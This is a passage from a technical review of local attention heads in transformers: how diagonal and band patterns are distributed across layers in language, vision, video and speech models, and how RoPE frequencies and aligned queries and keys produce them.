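| Qwen, lag 3 or 4 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| **Qwen, any lag** | 49 | 12 | 29 | 28 | 118 |

The listed heads make up about 25% of Gemma's 448 heads, 10% of Llama's 1,024 and 15% of Qwen's 784.

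Heads that attend to the main diagonal (lag 0) are often in later layers, contrary to the common view. All 23 of Qwen's main-diagonal heads are in layers 14 to 25, so the first half of the network has none. In Llama, 18 of the 61 are in the final layer, where they make up more than half of the 32 heads. Gemma has many in its first half, but its final layer has the most, with 12 of 16 heads. Some main-diagonal heads attend almost only to the current token, with an average weight on the diagonal that rounds to 1.000 in layers 0, 26 and 27 of Gemma and layers 18 and 19 of Qwen.

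Lines at lag 1 are more common in early layers. The first quarter of the network contains 56% of them in Gemma, 50% in Qwen and 34% in Llama, compared with 25% if they were spread evenly. Qwen also has a second group near the end, with 23 heads in its last seven layers.

The heads that attend most strongly at lag 1 can be at any depth. Qwen's top three are in layers 21, 13 and 0, with average weights of 0.70, 0.66 and 0.66. Llama's top two are in layers 0 and 14, at 0.56 and 0.52. Gemma's strongest is in layer 0, at 0.90, and its next strongest is in layer 19, at only 0.36. A model's sharpest examples can therefore be misleading about where most such heads are. Cheng and colleagues illustrate lags 0, 1 and 2 in Qwen with heads from layers 18, 21 and 1, although half of the model's lag-1 heads are in its first seven layers.

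Across the three models, the first quarter of the layers contains 34 of the 56 heads at lag 2 and 10 of the 11 at lag 3 or 4. Some of these heads have a band of attention across several lags. One head in layer 0 of Gemma passes at every lag from 1 to 4, with at least 70% of its attention on those four lags. Llama has a similar head in layer 0 and Qwen has one in layer 1, each with more than half of its attention on the same lags.

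When all five lags are combined, early layers no longer have the most listed heads in every model. Llama has 50 listed heads in its first half and 51 in its second, Qwen has 61 and 57, and Gemma has 69 and 45. The first quarter still contains the most listed heads in Gemma and Qwen, but in Llama the last quarter does. So whether local heads are mainly in early layers depends partly on whether the count includes heads that attend to the current token.

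These lists leave out some kinds of local attention. A head that spreads its weight evenly over the last 50 tokens puts only 2% on each sub-diagonal, so it fails the test at every lag. In a text of 6,000 tokens, that head is still clearly local. Heads like this, with wide bands, could therefore be common in any part of the network without appearing in the table.

Early heads can also have faint lines far from the main diagonal. Cheng and colleagues list selected long-range examples from Llama at lags from 563 to 3,915, all in layers 0 and 1. Each line holds an average of at least 0.1% of its head's attention. Two heads in layer 1 have a line at lag 3,827 and also pass the 10% threshold at lag 1, the previous token.

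### How many heads attend mainly to the current token

A 10% threshold includes heads that put most of their attention elsewhere. *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention* (Súkeník, Lampert and colleagues, 2026) counts heads with at least 40% of their attention on the main diagonal. It uses texts of about 256 tokens from children's stories, Shakespeare, Wikipedia and Python code. At that length, attention spread evenly over the current and earlier tokens would put about 2.4% on the main diagonal.

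By this stricter test, 6% of the heads in GPT-2 medium are diagonal (about 23 of 384), compared with 0.6% in Llama 3.1-8B (about 6 of 1,024) and 9.5% in Gemma 7B (about 43 of 448). Cheng and colleagues used a lower threshold and found 6% in Llama3-8B and 17% in Gemma-7B. The two studies used different texts and slightly different versions of Llama, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that most of Llama's main-diagonal lines are weak, while about half of Gemma's are strong.

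The figure for Llama is low largely because most of its heads are sinks. Súkeník and colleagues count a head as a strong sink if it puts at least 40% of its attention on the start token, and they note that the 0.6% is more than a tenth of all the heads that are not sinks. This means that fewer than about 6% of Llama's heads are not strong sinks, and among those, attending to the current token is fairly common.

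These percentages apply to whole models, but Cheng and colleagues' lists of the strongest diagonal heads give some idea of where those heads are. Llama's top three are in layers 31, 12 and 16, with average weights of 0.96, 0.70 and 0.54, and Gemma's are in layers 0, 26 and 27. Heads that pass the stricter test are therefore unlikely to be concentrated in the early layers.

### Broad attention in early layers

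Early layers also contain some of the least local heads. In BERT, Clark and colleagues found heads whose attention has very high entropy, especially in the lower layers and most of all in the first. These heads typically put at most 10% of their attention on any single word, and their output is roughly an average of all the words in the passage, regardless of order. The first layer also contains one of the sharp next-token heads, so the layer as a whole can't be classified as local or non-local.

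*PyramidKV* (2024) describes information in the lower layers of language models as spread over many tokens, and in the higher layers as concentrated in a few. This seems to contradict the common view that early layers attend mostly to nearby tokens. The paper uses the difference between layers to save memory. When a model generates text, it stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens so that later tokens can attend to them, and this store grows with the length of the text. *PyramidKV* keeps the keys and values of only some tokens and gives the lower layers more space than the higher ones.

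*Hold Onto That Thought* (2025) repeats this account and tests the method on grade-school math problems. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solved 79% of them with room for 512 tokens and 3% with room for 128. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B solved only 22% with room for 512. These results depend on the whole method, including its choice of tokens to keep, so they do not show whether the early layers need more space.

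An early layer can be both more local and more spread out than a later one, because locality depends on how near the attended tokens are, while spread depends on how evenly attention is divided among them. Suppose that an early layer puts half of its attention on the last 10 tokens and spreads the other half evenly over 4,000 more. Its entropy equals that of even attention over about 400 tokens, so it counts as broad. It also has a clear band near the diagonal, because the last 10 tokens receive about 200 times the attention they would get if it were spread evenly. Now suppose that a later layer puts 90% of its attention on the first token and spreads the rest evenly over 4,000 others. Its entropy equals that of even attention over only about three tokens, although it has no preference for nearby tokens.

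A transformer can also work without local heads. The two-layer model in *On the Emergence of Syntax by Means of Local Interaction* learned to decide whether a string of up to 12 symbols was a legal arithmetic expression. It remained fully accurate on strings of 1,000 symbols, while three smaller transformers fell to near chance by 50 symbols. The accurate model's attention maps showed columns instead of a diagonal band.

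Its attention is far from even, although its average attention distance is close to the value for even attention. If every token attended to a single position a fifth of the way along the string, the average distance would be 0.34 of the string length, compared with 0.33 for even attention. The evidence against a diagonal band comes from the attention matrices. It is uncertain how far the result applies to language models. This model has to give one answer for the whole string, which may favour collecting information at a few positions, whereas a language model has to predict the next token at every position.

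### How much sinks and averaging explain

Averaging over heads may explain part of the disagreement about early layers. BERT's first layer has both a next-token head and very broad heads, so it could look local when the attention matrices are averaged but broad when the entropies are averaged.

Sinks are a more serious problem because they change with depth. In GPT-2 and Llama-2, the first layers put relatively little attention on the first token, and later layers put a great deal there. Weight that goes to the sink is missing from the sub-diagonals. Take a head that spreads its attention evenly over lags 0 to 4. Without a sink, each lag gets 20%, and the head passes the 10% threshold at all five. If the same head gives 60% to the sink and spreads the rest evenly, each lag gets 8%, and the head passes at none of them.

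Cheng and colleagues leave the first four positions out of their averages, but the weights on other tokens are still lower because of the sink. The early layers' strong lead at lags 2 to 4 may therefore be partly an artefact, since a band of several tokens in a later layer could fall below the threshold. Rescaling each row without its sink and counting again would test this.

Rescaling gives a better idea of which tokens a head selects when it is not idle. The original weights are a better guide to how much information the head moves, because a head with 90% of its attention on a sink passes on only a little from its neighbours. A late head may therefore look local after rescaling and still matter much less than an early head with the same pattern.

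The early lead at lag 1 is less vulnerable to this problem because a sharp previous-token head can give almost 90% of its attention to a sink and still pass the threshold. The first two layers still contain 11 of Gemma's 39 heads at lag 1, 11 of Llama's 50 and 18 of Qwen's 86. If these heads were spread evenly across all layers, the first two would contain about 3, 3 and 6. The excess is similar in all three models and occurs in the same two layers that Xiao and colleagues found to be local in Llama-2.

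Most heads in those two layers still lack a strong line at lag 1. Only 34% have one in Gemma, 17% in Llama and 32% in Qwen. Including the main diagonal and lags 2 to 4 raises these shares to 53%, 19% and 39%. Some of the remaining heads may have wider bands, which these counts miss, but on this evidence an early layer is a mixture of head types with an unusually large number of local heads. A head in layer 0 is more likely than the average head to attend to the previous token, but confirming that it does requires checking its attention matrix.

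## Where local heads sit in image, video and speech models

In image models, local heads often appear in the early layers, but this depends on the training data and method. In speech recognisers the order is often reversed, with broad attention in the lower layers and near-diagonal attention in the upper ones.

In an image model, local attention can also appear far from the diagonal of the attention matrix, because a transformer processes an image as a sequence, usually row by row. In a 32 × 32 image with one token per pixel, the pixel to the left is one step back, but the pixel directly above is 32 steps back. A head that attends to both produces one line at lag 1 and another at lag 32. Most image studies therefore measure distance in the image instead of along the sequence.

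### Image models

In *Generating Long Sequences with Sparse Transformers*, Child, Gray and colleagues (2019) trained a 128-layer transformer with full attention to generate small colour photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset. Many early layers attended to a small area around the current pixel, much like a convolution, which slides a small filter across an image. In layers 19 and 20, attention split into a row pattern and a column pattern, which together can cover the whole image in two steps. Some other layers attended across the whole image, depending on its content. In layers 64 to 128, attention was typically very sparse, and many positions were active only for specific inputs. These results fit the common view that early layers attend locally, but they come from looking at attention maps, not from counting the local heads in each layer.

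In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) measured attention distance for every head of a vision transformer, which predicts what a picture shows from its patches. In the lowest layers, some heads attended to most of the image, while others consistently attended to nearby patches. Attention distance increased with depth. The local heads were less pronounced when a convolutional network processed the image first, which suggests that early local attention serves a similar function to early convolutions.

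Whether lower layers develop local heads also depends on the amount of training data. Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021), in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, averaged attention distances over 5,000 images. In large models trained on about 300 million images, the two lowest layers had both local and global heads, and the two highest had only global ones. The same architectures trained only on ImageNet's 1.3 million images did not develop local attention in their lower layers.

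The ImageNet-only models were also much less accurate, and Raghu and colleagues suggest that local attention may be important for good performance. However, too little data could reduce both accuracy and locality without one causing the other. Model size matters too. *Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol* points out that a smaller model in Raghu and colleagues' study developed some local attention from ImageNet alone.

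*Teaching Matters* (2022) compares vision transformers trained with six methods. In all of them, the initial layers had more global heads, and attention distances fell around layers 3 to 6. GPT-2 small has a similar pattern, with the shortest distances in layers 2 to 4.

In the later layers, the mix of local and global heads depended strongly on the training method. The models trained on labels, on captions or by matching different views of an image had only global heads in their last layers. The models trained to reconstruct hidden parts of an image kept both local and global heads. *Revealing the Dark Secrets of Masked Image Modeling* (2022) reports a similar result for another reconstruction method, with local and global heads in every layer. One plausible reason is that filling in a missing patch requires detail from its surroundings, while a label depends on the whole image.

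Token size also affects locality. *An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches* (2024) compares a model whose tokens are single pixels with one whose tokens are 2 × 2 pixel patches. The single-pixel model attended more locally in its early layers, even with distance measured relative to image size.

### The effect of the training protocol

The vision transformers in these comparisons differ in several ways at once. *Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol*, from May 2026, keeps the architecture and optimiser fixed and changes only how the training images and labels are prepared. Its small model has eight layers of eight heads and about 2.4 million parameters, and it divides each image into an 8 × 8 grid of patches.

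The baseline protocol only crops and flips the images. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, the modern protocol adds three techniques:

- CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image into another and mixes their labels in proportion to area.
- AutoAugment applies a set of changes to colour and geometry.
- Label smoothing makes the target labels slightly less certain.

The study trained the model with all eight combinations. The table gives the lowest distance of any head, as a fraction of the grid's diagonal, and the lowest entropy of any head, as a fraction of the maximum.

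| CutMix | AutoAugment | Label smoothing | Lowest distance | Lowest entropy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 0.316 | 0.551 | 48.5% |
| no | no | yes | 0.315 | 0.635 | 49.2% |
| no | yes | no | 0.254 | 0.763 | 55.2% |
| no | yes | yes | 0.210 | 0.644 | 55.6% |
| yes | no | no | 0.021 | 0.096 | 55.1% |
| yes | no | yes | 0.024 | 0.106 | 55.1% |
| yes | yes | no | 0.009 | 0.054 | 60.3% |
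| yes | yes | yes | 0.008 | 0.047 | 63.4% |

Attention spread evenly over this grid has a distance of about 0.42. Under the baseline protocol, head distances ranged from 0.316 to 0.588, with no clear difference between early and late layers. Under the modern protocol, the whole first layer was local and distances generally grew with depth, up to a maximum of 0.482. Entropy ranged from 0.551 to 0.958 under the baseline protocol and from 0.047 to 0.975 under the modern one, so the modern model had both very sharp and very broad heads.

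The most local head puts almost all its attention on the main diagonal. Neighbouring patches are 0.10 apart on this scale, so an average distance of 0.008 means more than 90% of the head's attention to patches stays on the current patch. The paper compares the model's progression from local to global attention with that of a convolutional network. This head fits the comparison poorly, because a convolution mixes neighbouring patches and this head hardly does.

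CutMix had by far the largest effect. *Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol* argues that CutMix makes the model classify images from only part of their area, so its early layers learn to use local detail. The paper concludes that the other two techniques have no independent effect, but AutoAugment alone reduced the lowest distance from 0.316 to 0.254. That reduction could be chance, since each combination was trained only once.

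The table also shows that accuracy can improve without local attention. CutMix and AutoAugment, each used alone, raised accuracy by almost the same amount, but only CutMix produced a strongly local head. This weakens the argument that large models trained on ImageNet alone perform poorly because they lack local heads.

The effect was much smaller on two other datasets. The lowest distance fell from 0.317 to 0.199 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.301 to 0.244 on Tiny-ImageNet, where a simpler colour adjustment replaced AutoAugment. It is uncertain whether CutMix would have the same effect in a large model. Still, the CIFAR-100 result shows that a vision transformer can learn local attention from 50,000 images or fewer.

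### Video models

Many video generators put the patches of all frames into one sequence, so their attention matrix consists of square tiles, one for each pair of frames. A tile on the main diagonal contains attention within a single frame, which may still reach from one side of the picture to the other.

Ding, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Efficient-vDiT* that tiles on the main diagonal of the Open-Sora-Plan model's attention maps held values 2.80 times as high as the other tiles on average. This is a moderate preference for the current frame. In a clip of eight frames, a diagonal tile with 2.80 times the weight of each other tile in its row would receive 29% of the attention, compared with 12.5% if attention were even.

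Tiles also differed more from the first frame's tile the further they were from it in time. When Ding and colleagues compared two prompts, a landscape and a portrait, roughly 90% of the positions with the largest weights were the same, so the pattern depends little on what a particular video shows. The pattern varied across layers, but the average ratio of 2.80 does not show whether the early layers were the most diagonal.

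Averaging over heads also hides two kinds of locality. *Sparse VideoGen* (2025) divides heads into spatial and temporal. Spatial heads attend mainly to nearby patches in the same frame, which produces blocks in the attention map. Temporal heads attend to the same place in different frames, which produces evenly spaced parallel diagonals. If a frame has 1,000 tokens, the same place in the previous frame is 1,000 tokens back, so a head that is local in space appears far from the main diagonal. *Controlling Motion Transfer in Diffusion Transformers via Attention Heads* (2026) finds the same two types and reports that temporal heads follow the movement of objects more accurately.

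*Head Forcing* (2026) examines a model that generates video one block at a time. Its local heads, which attend to the current block and its immediate neighbour, were mostly in layers 0 to 8. Heads that gathered information from a long stretch of earlier video were most common in layers 8 to 27. This is one of the clearest examples of the common view that local heads sit in early layers, although "local" here means close in time, not necessarily close together within a frame.

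*Temporal-Attention Head Specialization During Video Diffusion Training* (2026) follows the temporal heads in nine training runs of Open-Sora models, which compute attention between frames separately from attention within them. Attention became much more concentrated in a minority of heads during training, while the average concentration over all heads stayed flat or fell. The first temporal block was the only location that consistently stood out across runs. In the 760-million-parameter models, the selected heads developed a few similar patterns of attention between nearby frames. The study could not establish that these heads improve video quality.

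### Speech models

Zhang, Loweimi and colleagues (2020), in *On the Usefulness of Self-Attention for Automatic Speech Recognition with Transformers*, found that attention became more diagonal with depth. They measured this in the encoder, the part of a speech recogniser that processes the sound, with a score called diagonality:

diagonality = average over i of (1 − Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ |i − j| / maxⱼ |i − j|)

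The score is 1 when every position attends only to itself and 0 when every position attends as far away as possible. Attention spread evenly across all positions scores about 0.56 on a long recording.

In the 12-layer encoder, the average score was 0.575 in layer 1, so that layer was hardly more local than attention spread evenly. The average rose to 0.925 in layer 12, but not steadily. It was 0.843 in layers 7 and 8, then about 0.80 in layers 9 and 10. Heads within a layer differed greatly. Layer 6 had two heads above 0.98 and two below 0.69. A separate six-layer encoder had a head with a score of 0.979 in its first layer, so early local heads can occur in speech models too.

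Zhang and colleagues also trained 12-layer encoders whose upper layers had no attention. With no attention in the top two layers, the share of wrong characters on one test set rose only from 3.5% to 3.6%, but with none in the top six it rose to 4.2%. This supports the idea that attention in the top layers moves little useful information between positions.

In *Understanding the Role of Self Attention for Efficient Speech Recognition*, Shim, Choi and Sung (2022) studied a 16-layer Conformer, a transformer with a convolution added to each layer. In the broad heads of layers 1 to 8, positions attended to similar speech sounds anywhere in the recording, such as an "s" to a "z". In layers 9 to 16, attention was mostly near the diagonal.

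Shim and colleagues also trained a classifier to identify the speech sound at each position. Its accuracy rose from 53.8% before the first layer to 81.7% after layer 8, then fell in the upper layers. They suggest that the lower layers even out differences in pronunciation by combining similar sounds, and that the upper layers turn neighbouring sounds into text. In *Similarity and Content-based Phonetic Self Attention for Speech Recognition*, Shim and Sung attribute the sound-matching in the lower layers to the dot product between queries and keys.

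Alastruey, Ferrando and colleagues (2022), in *On the Locality of Attention in Direct Speech Translation*, found a similar order in a 12-layer encoder that translates English speech into German text. Layer 11 had a clear diagonal pattern, with 65% of all contributions on the main diagonal. This figure includes each position's own vector from the residual stream, so it is not an attention weight, and it was about the same in every layer.

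Comparing layers at the same window size gives better evidence. With a window of 17 positions, 35% of contributions came from outside the window in layer 1 and 13% in layer 11. With a window of five, 32% came from outside in layer 2 and 17% in layer 5. The first three layers were therefore the least local. The narrowest clear bands were in layers 4 and 5, and the bands generally widened towards the top, where patterns corresponding to whole words appeared.

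*Aligner-Encoders* (2025), a more recent study, complicates this order. In its 17-layer speech encoder, one head in layer 4 was highly diagonal, while other heads in the early and middle layers had different mixtures of local and global attention. In layers 14 and 15, every head moved information to the positions where the model produces its text. For a phrase of 12 word pieces, 12 output positions drew on successive points along the recording. This also produced a slanting line, but it was not local attention, because the later output positions drew on sounds far from their own place in the sequence.

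Convolutions may explain part of the difference between speech and image models. The speech encoders of Zhang and colleagues and Alastruey and colleagues both have two convolutional layers before the transformer, which mix neighbouring slices of sound before attention begins. The convolutions in the Conformer cover about 1.2 seconds. In the image models of Dosovitskiy and colleagues, adding convolutions at the start made early local heads less pronounced, and the same could happen in speech. However, Shim and colleagues argue that their convolutions do not change the role of attention much. Training the same speech encoder with and without convolutions would test their effect directly.

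### Similar neighbours

Neighbouring tokens often resemble each other in images, video and speech. Two adjacent patches may show the same blue sky, consecutive frames are often nearly identical, and one speech sound usually lasts for several slices of the recording. A head that gives high scores to similar tokens can therefore produce a band even without position information. This is much less likely in text, where adjacent words such as "the" and "cat" usually have different embeddings.

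Shim and colleagues allowed for this effect when they measured attention between matching sounds by leaving out unbroken runs of the same sound, which would mostly have reflected attention near the diagonal. The remaining matches were further apart, since the same sound occurs many times in a recording. Matching by content can therefore produce both a band and broad attention. In images, *An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches* shows that early-layer attention from the central pixel already picks out the foreground object, which may cover much of the picture.

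Similarity between neighbours is not enough to make a model learn local heads. The small vision transformer was trained on the same dataset under both protocols, but its first layer became strongly local only with CutMix. Neighbouring patches are also similar in ImageNet images, yet the large models trained on ImageNet alone lacked early local attention.

Position information could also produce these bands. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that the model learns similar position embeddings for nearby patches, so a head that matches similar vectors could attend more to neighbours because of their content, their positions or both. Attention distances cannot separate these causes, but shuffling an image's patches while leaving the position embeddings in place could. The band should survive the shuffle if it comes from position and break up if it comes from content.

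## How position information produces diagonals and bands

A diagonal or band appears in an attention matrix when a head's scores depend mainly on the distance between two tokens rather than on which tokens they are. In models that use RoPE, this can happen when a head gives every token nearly the same query and nearly the same key, so that only the rotations distinguish the tokens. GPT-2 uses learned position vectors instead of rotations, and these vectors and the causal mask help its heads attend to nearby tokens.

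### Scores that depend only on distance

RoPE rotates each pair of numbers in a query or key at its own frequency, which is the angle in radians that the pair turns per token. A pair of numbers is an arrow in a plane, and the dot product of two arrows is the product of their lengths times the cosine of the angle between them. Leaving out the division by √dₖ, the score is therefore a sum of cosines, one for each pair:

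sᵢⱼ = Σₗ Aₗ cos(θₗ(i − j) + φₗ)

Here θₗ is the frequency of pair l. The amplitude Aₗ is the length of the query's arrow times the length of the key's arrow, and the phase φₗ is the angle between the two arrows before rotation.

In most heads the amplitudes and phases change with the tokens, because queries and keys depend on content. Cheng and colleagues argue that slash-dominant heads are an exception because their queries and keys, before rotation, are almost the same for every token. The amplitudes and phases are then nearly constant, so the score depends mainly on the distance i − j. This makes the score nearly the same along each sub-diagonal, and the attention matrix has a line at whichever distance makes the sum largest.

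The phases determine that distance. If they are all zero, every cosine peaks at distance 0 and the line is the main diagonal. For a line at lag k, each key arrow must be ahead of its query arrow by the angle RoPE turns in k steps, so φₗ = −kθₗ.

### An example with two frequencies

Suppose a head has only two pairs, with frequencies of 1 and 0.5, both with amplitude 4 and phase 0. Its score at distance d is 4 cos(d) + 4 cos(0.5d). The second row of scores is for the same head with phases of −1 and −0.5.

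| Distance | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 12 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phases 0 and 0 | 8.00 | 5.67 | 0.50 | −3.68 | 7.22 | 7.54 |
| Phases −1 and −0.5 | 5.67 | 8.00 | 5.67 | 0.50 | 2.85 | 7.22 |

With phases of 0, the last token of a four-token text puts about 91% of its attention weight on itself and 9% on the previous token. The other phases move the peak back by one step, so the previous token gets 84% and the tokens on either side of it get 8% each.

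Lower frequencies widen the line into a band. With frequencies of 0.1 and 0.05 and phases of 0, the score changes ten times more slowly with distance. It falls to 5.67 only at distance 10, and a token five steps back still gets about half as much weight as the current one.

The last two columns of the table show a problem. At a distance of about 12.6 tokens, the first pair has made two full turns and the second pair one, so both cosines are back near their maximum. In a text of 14 tokens, the last token puts only 46% of its attention weight on itself and 50% on the tokens 12 and 13 steps back.

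Adding more frequencies moves this repeat further away. A third pair with the same amplitude and a frequency of 0.25 raises the peak to 12 and lowers the score at distance 13 to 3.6, but the score returns to almost 12 at distance 25. Real heads have many more pairs (64 in Qwen2.5-7B and 128 in Gemma-7B), with frequencies that are not simple multiples of one another.

### Why the queries and keys are so alike

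To measure how alike a head's queries are, Cheng and colleagues calculated the share of their total squared length that lies along a single direction. This share is 100% if all the queries point the same way. In each of the three models they studied, the average share for slash-dominant heads was above 90% for the queries, the keys or both. The averages over all heads were lower.

The token vectors that enter these heads vary much more. For the strongest slash-dominant heads, a single direction accounts for only 17% to 46% of the vectors' squared length. The query and key weights must therefore remove most of the differences between tokens.

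For example, the token vectors (1, 2) and (1, −2) point in very different directions, with a cosine of −0.6, but have the same first component. A matrix that multiplies the first component by 10 and the second by 0.5 turns them into (10, 1) and (10, −1), which have a cosine of 0.98. The original vectors lie on a cone, meaning that they form the same angle with a central axis, and the matrix stretches the vectors along that axis.

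Cheng and colleagues found this arrangement in the first layers of Gemma and Llama, where the input is just the token embeddings. For each head, they took the direction that contributes most to its queries or keys and measured how much the embeddings' components along that direction vary across the vocabulary. The standard deviation was only 4% to 8% of the mean in Gemma's short-range heads and 20% to 34% in Llama's, so Llama's cone is looser. Along a random direction, the standard deviation was at least about ten times the mean.

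Qwen2.5 instead makes its keys similar by adding a fixed vector, called a bias, to each one. In seven slash-dominant heads of the first layer, this bias is 12 to 66 times as long as the part of the key that depends on the token, so the keys are nearly identical. Queries also get a bias, but it is only 1.3 to 13 times as long as their token-dependent part, and they vary more.

These explanations cover only the first layer. Deeper layers receive vectors that already depend on the surrounding text, and it is still unclear why queries and keys align there. This gap is substantial because some of the strongest lines are in the middle and last layers.

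The account also fits some heads better than others. A perfectly regular line requires the queries to be like one another and the keys to be like one another. If only the keys are alike, each row still depends only on distance, but its peak can move when the query changes. In each model, the three strongest heads at lag 1 all have a query or key share of about 90% or more. But one head in layer 26 of Gemma puts practically all its weight on the main diagonal with shares of only 78% for queries and 73% for keys, so content may also contribute to that diagonal.

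*TriAttention* (2026) supports the cosine account with evidence from newer models. In Qwen3-8B, the queries and keys cluster tightly around fixed centres in about 90% of heads, whether the text is mathematics, code or chat. The study put each head's average query and key into the cosine formula and compared the resulting curve with the head's actual scores at distances of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. The correlation was 0.72 for the first head of the first layer, and the mean over all heads was above 0.5 in each of three models.

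A correlation of 0.72 means the curve accounts for about half of the variation in the scores at those distances. Much of the rest comes from the tokens themselves. *TriAttention* also shows that similar queries and keys do not always produce a local head. The curve can peak at short or very long distances, depending on its amplitudes and phases.

### Random tokens and missing frequencies

Diagonal lines in attention do not require meaningful text. Cheng and colleagues tested slash-dominant heads on prompts of tokens drawn at random from the model's vocabulary, which have no grammar, phrases or related neighbours. Most of the heads kept more than half of their score on these prompts.

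Many diagonal lines were stronger on random tokens than on real text. The score of Gemma's sharpest previous-token head, in layer 0, rose from 0.904 on real text to 0.999 on random tokens, and that of a previous-token head in layer 1 of Llama rose from 0.333 to 0.749. Eight of the nine strongest lag-1 heads across the three models scored higher on random tokens. One likely reason is that certain words in real text attract attention because of their content, which takes weight away from the diagonal.

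Content seems to matter more at lags 3 and 4, where 8 of the 11 lines reported in the study became weaker on random tokens. One Qwen head's value at lag 4 fell from 0.114 to 0.049. Real bands may therefore combine a peak that comes from position with some attention to related words nearby.

The test is less informative about the main diagonal. A random token is still identical to itself, so a head that matches tokens by content could keep its diagonal without using position.

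In a second experiment, Cheng and colleagues tested the rotations directly. They divided the frequencies into high, medium and low groups and left six pairs (about a tenth of the total) from one group unrotated. An unrotated pair adds the same amount to the score at every distance, so it can no longer help produce a peak. The table gives the slash scores of three previous-token heads.

| Head | Original | Six high frequencies unrotated | Six medium | Six low |
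|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, layer 0 | 0.904 | 0.043 | 0.902 | 0.902 |
| Llama, layer 14 | 0.516 | 0.077 | 0.509 | 0.515 |
| Qwen, layer 21 | 0.699 | 0.114 | 0.653 | 0.693 |

The high frequencies matter most because they change the score most from one token to the next. Moving one token turns the arrow by 57 degrees at a frequency of 1, but by less than a tenth of a degree at a frequency of 0.001.

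Some heads respond less clearly. The weight of a previous-token head in layer 19 of Gemma fell from 0.364 to 0.282 whichever group of frequencies lost its rotation, so the drop is little evidence of which frequencies that head uses. Heads on the main diagonal often kept most of their weight, and one in layer 18 of Qwen went from 1.000 to 0.967 when the six high frequencies lost their rotation.

Cheng and colleagues also prove that training can produce a previous-token head under these conditions. Their model has two attention layers and learns from a list of examples in which each answer directly follows its input. All token embeddings lie on a cone, and the cosines add up to a nearly flat curve with a single peak. The first layer learns to attend to the previous token, so that each answer's representation also includes its input. The second layer then learns to find the answer whose input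 matches the question.

The proof shows these conditions are sufficient, but it greatly simplifies the problem. The first layer's queries and keys can use only the component that all tokens share, so the head cannot learn to match content. The task also rewards attention at lag 1. The result therefore does not establish that large language models develop their local heads in the same way.

### How Gemma uses the highest frequencies

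RoPE allows a head to favor nearby tokens, which produces a band, but does not force it to. Su and colleagues presented RoPE as a method that weakens the connection between distant tokens. *Round and Round We Go! What Makes Rotary Positional Encodings Useful?* (Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues, 2024) shows that this depends on the queries and keys. The score tends to fall with distance if the query and key are the same vector with all entries equal. If they are independent random vectors, the average score is zero at every distance. For any query and any distance, some key makes the score highest at exactly that distance.

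Barbero and colleagues measured the average lengths of the query and key vectors at each frequency in Gemma 7B. These lengths limit how much a frequency can contribute to the attention score. In every layer, the longest vectors were at low frequencies, and high frequencies were noticeably active mainly in the first and last layers.

Two of the 16 heads in Gemma's first layer stood out for their use of the highest frequencies. One attends to the current token and the other to the previous token. Both are among the sharpest local heads that Cheng and colleagues found in Gemma. A diagonal head in the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B also relies on high frequencies.

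A construction by Barbero and colleagues shows how such heads can work. For a main-diagonal head, let every query and key be the same arrow of length r, and rotate it at frequency g. The score is then r² cos(g(i − j)), which equals r² when a token attends to itself. At every other distance it is smaller, because a whole number of steps at one of RoPE's frequencies never adds up to an exact number of full turns. The weight on the current token is:

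Aᵢᵢ = 1 / (1 + Σⱼ exp(−r²(1 − cos(g(i − j))))), with j running over the earlier tokens

As r grows, every term in the sum shrinks towards zero and the weight approaches 1. For any maximum text length, a large enough r therefore makes the diagonal as sharp as desired. Rotating every key forward by one extra step produces a previous-token head. The phases of −1 and −0.5 in the two-frequency example apply this rotation.

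In the example's 14-token text, lengthening the arrows by raising both amplitudes from 4 to 40 increases the last token's weight on itself from 46% to 99%, because the softmax magnifies the small difference between a score at the peak and one near it.

Barbero and colleagues also prove that a single head without position information cannot do this if it reads the token embeddings directly. Two copies of the same word always get equal scores, so neither can receive more than half of the attention. In a deeper layer, earlier heads may already have made the two copies different.

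To check whether Gemma uses something like their construction, Barbero and colleagues compared attention scores with the highest value possible for queries and keys of the same lengths. In the first-layer diagonal head, a token's score with itself reached about 70% to 81% of that maximum for the six tokens with complete figures. In the previous-token head, the score at lag 1 reached only 18% to 45%. The diagonal head therefore fits the construction well, while the previous-token head fits it loosely. Even so, the previous token's score was more than 10 points above the current token's in every case, so the previous token received at least 20,000 times as much weight as the current one.

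RoPE's highest frequencies may not be necessary for predicting text well. Barbero and colleagues trained 2-billion-parameter Gemma models on Wikipedia with different versions of RoPE. Perplexity was 4.463 with all frequencies and 4.459 without the highest quarter, which leaves 0.1 radians per token as the fastest rotation. With no positional encoding, it was 4.859. The study does not report which local heads these models developed. Without the highest frequencies, local heads may have used slower rotations with larger query and key components, or relied more on the causal mask.

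Some heads combine position with content. One head in Gemma attends to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the start token. Its high frequencies select the position one step back, while a very low frequency adds a large positive amount to the start token's attention score and a large negative amount to the scores of other tokens. Its attention pattern therefore has only a few isolated points on the lag-1 line. Its slash score would be low when averaged over ordinary text, although it uses the same rotations as a previous-token head.

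### Peaks that come back

The construction by Barbero and colleagues fixes the length of the text and lets the arrows grow. Du, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *WavePrune*, instead fix the arrows and let the text grow without limit. They prove that if all queries are identical and all keys are identical, the score returns arbitrarily close to its maximum at infinitely many distances, for any number of frequencies. Adding frequencies can make these near-maximum scores much rarer but cannot eliminate them in an unlimited text.

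Partial repeats occur at distances that real models handle. Du and colleagues averaged the attention of a first-layer head in Qwen3-8B over 100 texts of 4,096 tokens. The head attends mainly to the previous token, but a considerable part of its weight falls on lines at larger lags, which they call ghost sub-diagonals. When they separated the score into its frequencies, the fast pairs alternated between positive and negative as distance increased.

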